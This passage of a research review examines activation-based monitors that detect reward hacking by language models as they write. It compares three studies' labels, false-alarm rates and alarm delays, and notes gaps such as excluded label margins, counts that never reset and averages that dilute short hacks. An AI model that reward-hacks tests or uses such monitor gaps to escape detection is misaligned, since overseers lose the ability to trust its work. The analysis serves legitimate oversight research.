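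To train the monitor, the researchers had another language model write about 1,000 responses. In about half, the model used an exploit. In a quarter, it considered one and rejected it, and in a quarter, it solved the problem without mentioning any. The researchers ran the base model on this text and trained a small network on its layer-11 activations. For each token, the network summarizes the activations so far in 128 numbers, one of which gives a hacking score between 0 and 1. The network doesn't use later tokens, so it could run while a model writes. The researchers then applied the unchanged monitor to 553 responses from the later model, 278 of which contained an exploit.

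The monitor separated hacking tokens from other tokens with an AUC of 0.995, but this figure excludes many of the difficult tokens. Fixed rules check each final answer for known exploits. If it contains one, the exploit code counts as hacking, as do passages where a language model judge finds that the model commits to the exploit. The evaluation excludes passages that only consider an exploit, anything the judge marked in responses without a known exploit, and a margin at each end of a hacking passage equal to 10% of its length.

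These exclusions make the labels cleaner, but they remove the cases that matter most for locating an onset. A model may mention an exploit before committing to it, and the AUC can't show whether the score rises at the first mention or at the decision. The rule also excludes 20 tokens at each end of a 200-token passage, where an early or late rise in the score would appear.

The test on whole responses does include the excluded tokens, and it flags a response if at least 20 tokens score above 0.7. It caught all 278 hacked responses and flagged 14 of the other 275, a false-alarm rate of 5.1%. Some of the 14 are arguably correct alarms. In one, the model commits to an exploit but stops before writing its answer. In another, the final answer contains a patch to the test report, although the response is labeled non-hacking. In six, the model discusses or proposes an exploit and then drops it.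 If only actual cheating counts as misbehavior, those six have no onset, so the monitor at least sometimes reacts to a hack the model only considers.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu call the 20-token rule exploratory. They chose its threshold after looking at the later model's responses, so the error rate on new responses could be higher.

The rule also limits how quickly an alarm can come. If every token from the onset scores above 0.7, the alarm comes at the 20th token, a delay of 19 tokens. If only half of them do, the delay is about 39 tokens. But if the model considered the exploit earlier and 15 tokens scored above 0.7 then, five more are enough to trigger the alarm, and the delay could be as short as four tokens. All of these delays would be fairly short compared with the average of 274 hacking tokens per response.

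Unlike a CUSUM, the count never resets, so long responses are more likely to cause false alarms. In the synthetic text, 0.265% of non-hacking tokens scored above 0.7. At that rate, a response without hacking would reach 20 such tokens after about 7,500 tokens on average. The test responses average only about 1,600 labeled tokens, so false alarms of this kind should be rare there, but they could be common in longer reasoning.

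Even with these reservations, the hacks look much easier to detect than the hallucinations Itkin studied. If the 275 responses without an exploit are of average length, a false-alarm rate of 5.1% corresponds to an average run length of roughly 30,000 tokens between false alarms. Itkin's detectors missed most hallucinations even at a run length of 100, which allows far more false alarms.

### The shift before the first labeled token

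Ustaomeroglu and Qu also looked for an earlier sign of hacking. They trained a second network without hacking labels and sorted its internal states into 64 clusters. They then used labeled responses to identify groups of clusters associated with hacking. At each token, they measured how much closer the state was to a hacking cluster than to any other.

They aligned the 278 hacked responses at their first labeled hacking token and averaged this measure from 400 tokens before it to 249 tokens after it. The average rises before the first labeled token. It also rises when only the 205 responses with at least 400 tokens before the label are included, so the rise is not due only to different responses contributing at different positions.

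Ustaomeroglu and Qu don't state how many tokens before the first label the shift begins. An average couldn't give the lead time for individual responses anyway. If 30% of responses began to discuss the exploit 200 tokens before the labeled passage and the other 70% switched abruptly at its start, the average would begin to rise 200 tokens early even though most responses gave no warning.

The rise may also reflect text a reader could already see. Ustaomeroglu and Qu acknowledge that earlier positions can contain discussion of exploits, which the labels don't count as hacking. One of the hacking-related groups also includes legitimate checks of the output format. The excluded margins could also add to the apparent lead, because if they come from inside the passage, the first labeled token of a 200-token passage is 20 tokens after its start.

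### Labels based on the model

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used labels with no information about timing. They fine-tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained a control version on ordinary instructions, a hacking version only on examples of reward hacking, and other versions on mixtures of the two.

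They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each activation vector with a few active features out of thousands. A classifier for each of the last four layers used these features to tell the hacking version from the control version. Every token from the hacking version therefore counted as hacking, even an ordinary "the" in an honest sentence, so the classifiers could have learned differences in writing style as well as signs of misbehavior.

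Testing on the mixed versions, which the classifiers had never seen, partly addresses this concern. When the models answered directly, F1 scores measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. But Wilhelm and colleagues don't report how often the monitor flagged honest answers from these versions.

The monitor makes one decision per response. It averages the scores of all reasoning tokens, or of all answer tokens if there is no reasoning, and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5. This average can easily stay below 0.5 when a hack is short. If 50 of 500 tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the average is 0.18 and the monitor does not flag the response. Unlike the average of the eight highest values, this average can fall as more tokens arrive, so checking it after every token would usually cause more false alarms than checking once at the end.

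Wilhelm and colleagues averaged the scores within blocks of 64 tokens to study timing. In Llama, the hacking score was high early in the reasoning and then declined. In Qwen, it rose toward the end. In Falcon, it rose late when 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning examples showed hacking, and was more even across the reasoning when the share was larger. They report that these patterns held for reasoning of about 64 to 512 tokens, but 64 tokens fill only one block, so the shortest responses can't show a change over time.

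Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that a monitor can often detect hacking well before the answer is complete, but the result for Qwen fits this conclusion poorly. The patterns are averages over many responses, so they don't show when hacking began in any one response. A monitor with one fixed threshold would tend to raise alarms earlier in Llama than in Qwen, even if the hacks began at the same point.

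### What a delay measurement would require

The three studies differ most in what their labels describe.

| | Labels describe | Timing result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | The final files | AUC by share of the final turn | 1% of honest runs, with 92% of shortcuts caught |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Passages in a response | Average shift around the first labeled token | 5.1% of responses without an exploit |
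| Wilhelm and colleagues | The model that wrote the response | Average score per 64 tokens | No rate reported |

To measure delay, annotators would have to mark the first token at which the model commits to a shortcut, without excluding a margin around it. They would separately mark any earlier discussion of the shortcut, so that researchers could calculate the delay from either point. In Jiang and colleagues' data, annotators would have to read every turn, because a shortcut may begin before the final turn.

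The researchers would then set the alarm threshold on separate honest responses, including some in which the model considers a hack and rejects it. Jiang and colleagues' test set has 32,608 runs without a shortcut, enough to set even a 0.1% false-alarm limit fairly reliably. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's test set has only 275 responses without an exploit, too few for a strict limit. Three false alarms would suggest a rate of about 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 3.2%. After fixing the threshold, the researchers would run the monitor on each hacked response token by token and report early alarms and misses along with the delays.

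A simple word search would be an important baseline for monitors that read activations. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's prompt names the exploits, and the model often repeats those names when it decides to use one. In Jiang and colleagues' test runs with read-only tests, 93% of the cheating solutions contained a comment naming the shortcut. A search for words such as "hack" or "hardcoded" might therefore raise an alarm about as early as an activation monitor.

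Ustaomeroglu and Qu already have the data for a first estimate. For each of the 278 hacked responses, they could count the tokens from the start of the first commitment passage to the 20th token that scores above 0.7.
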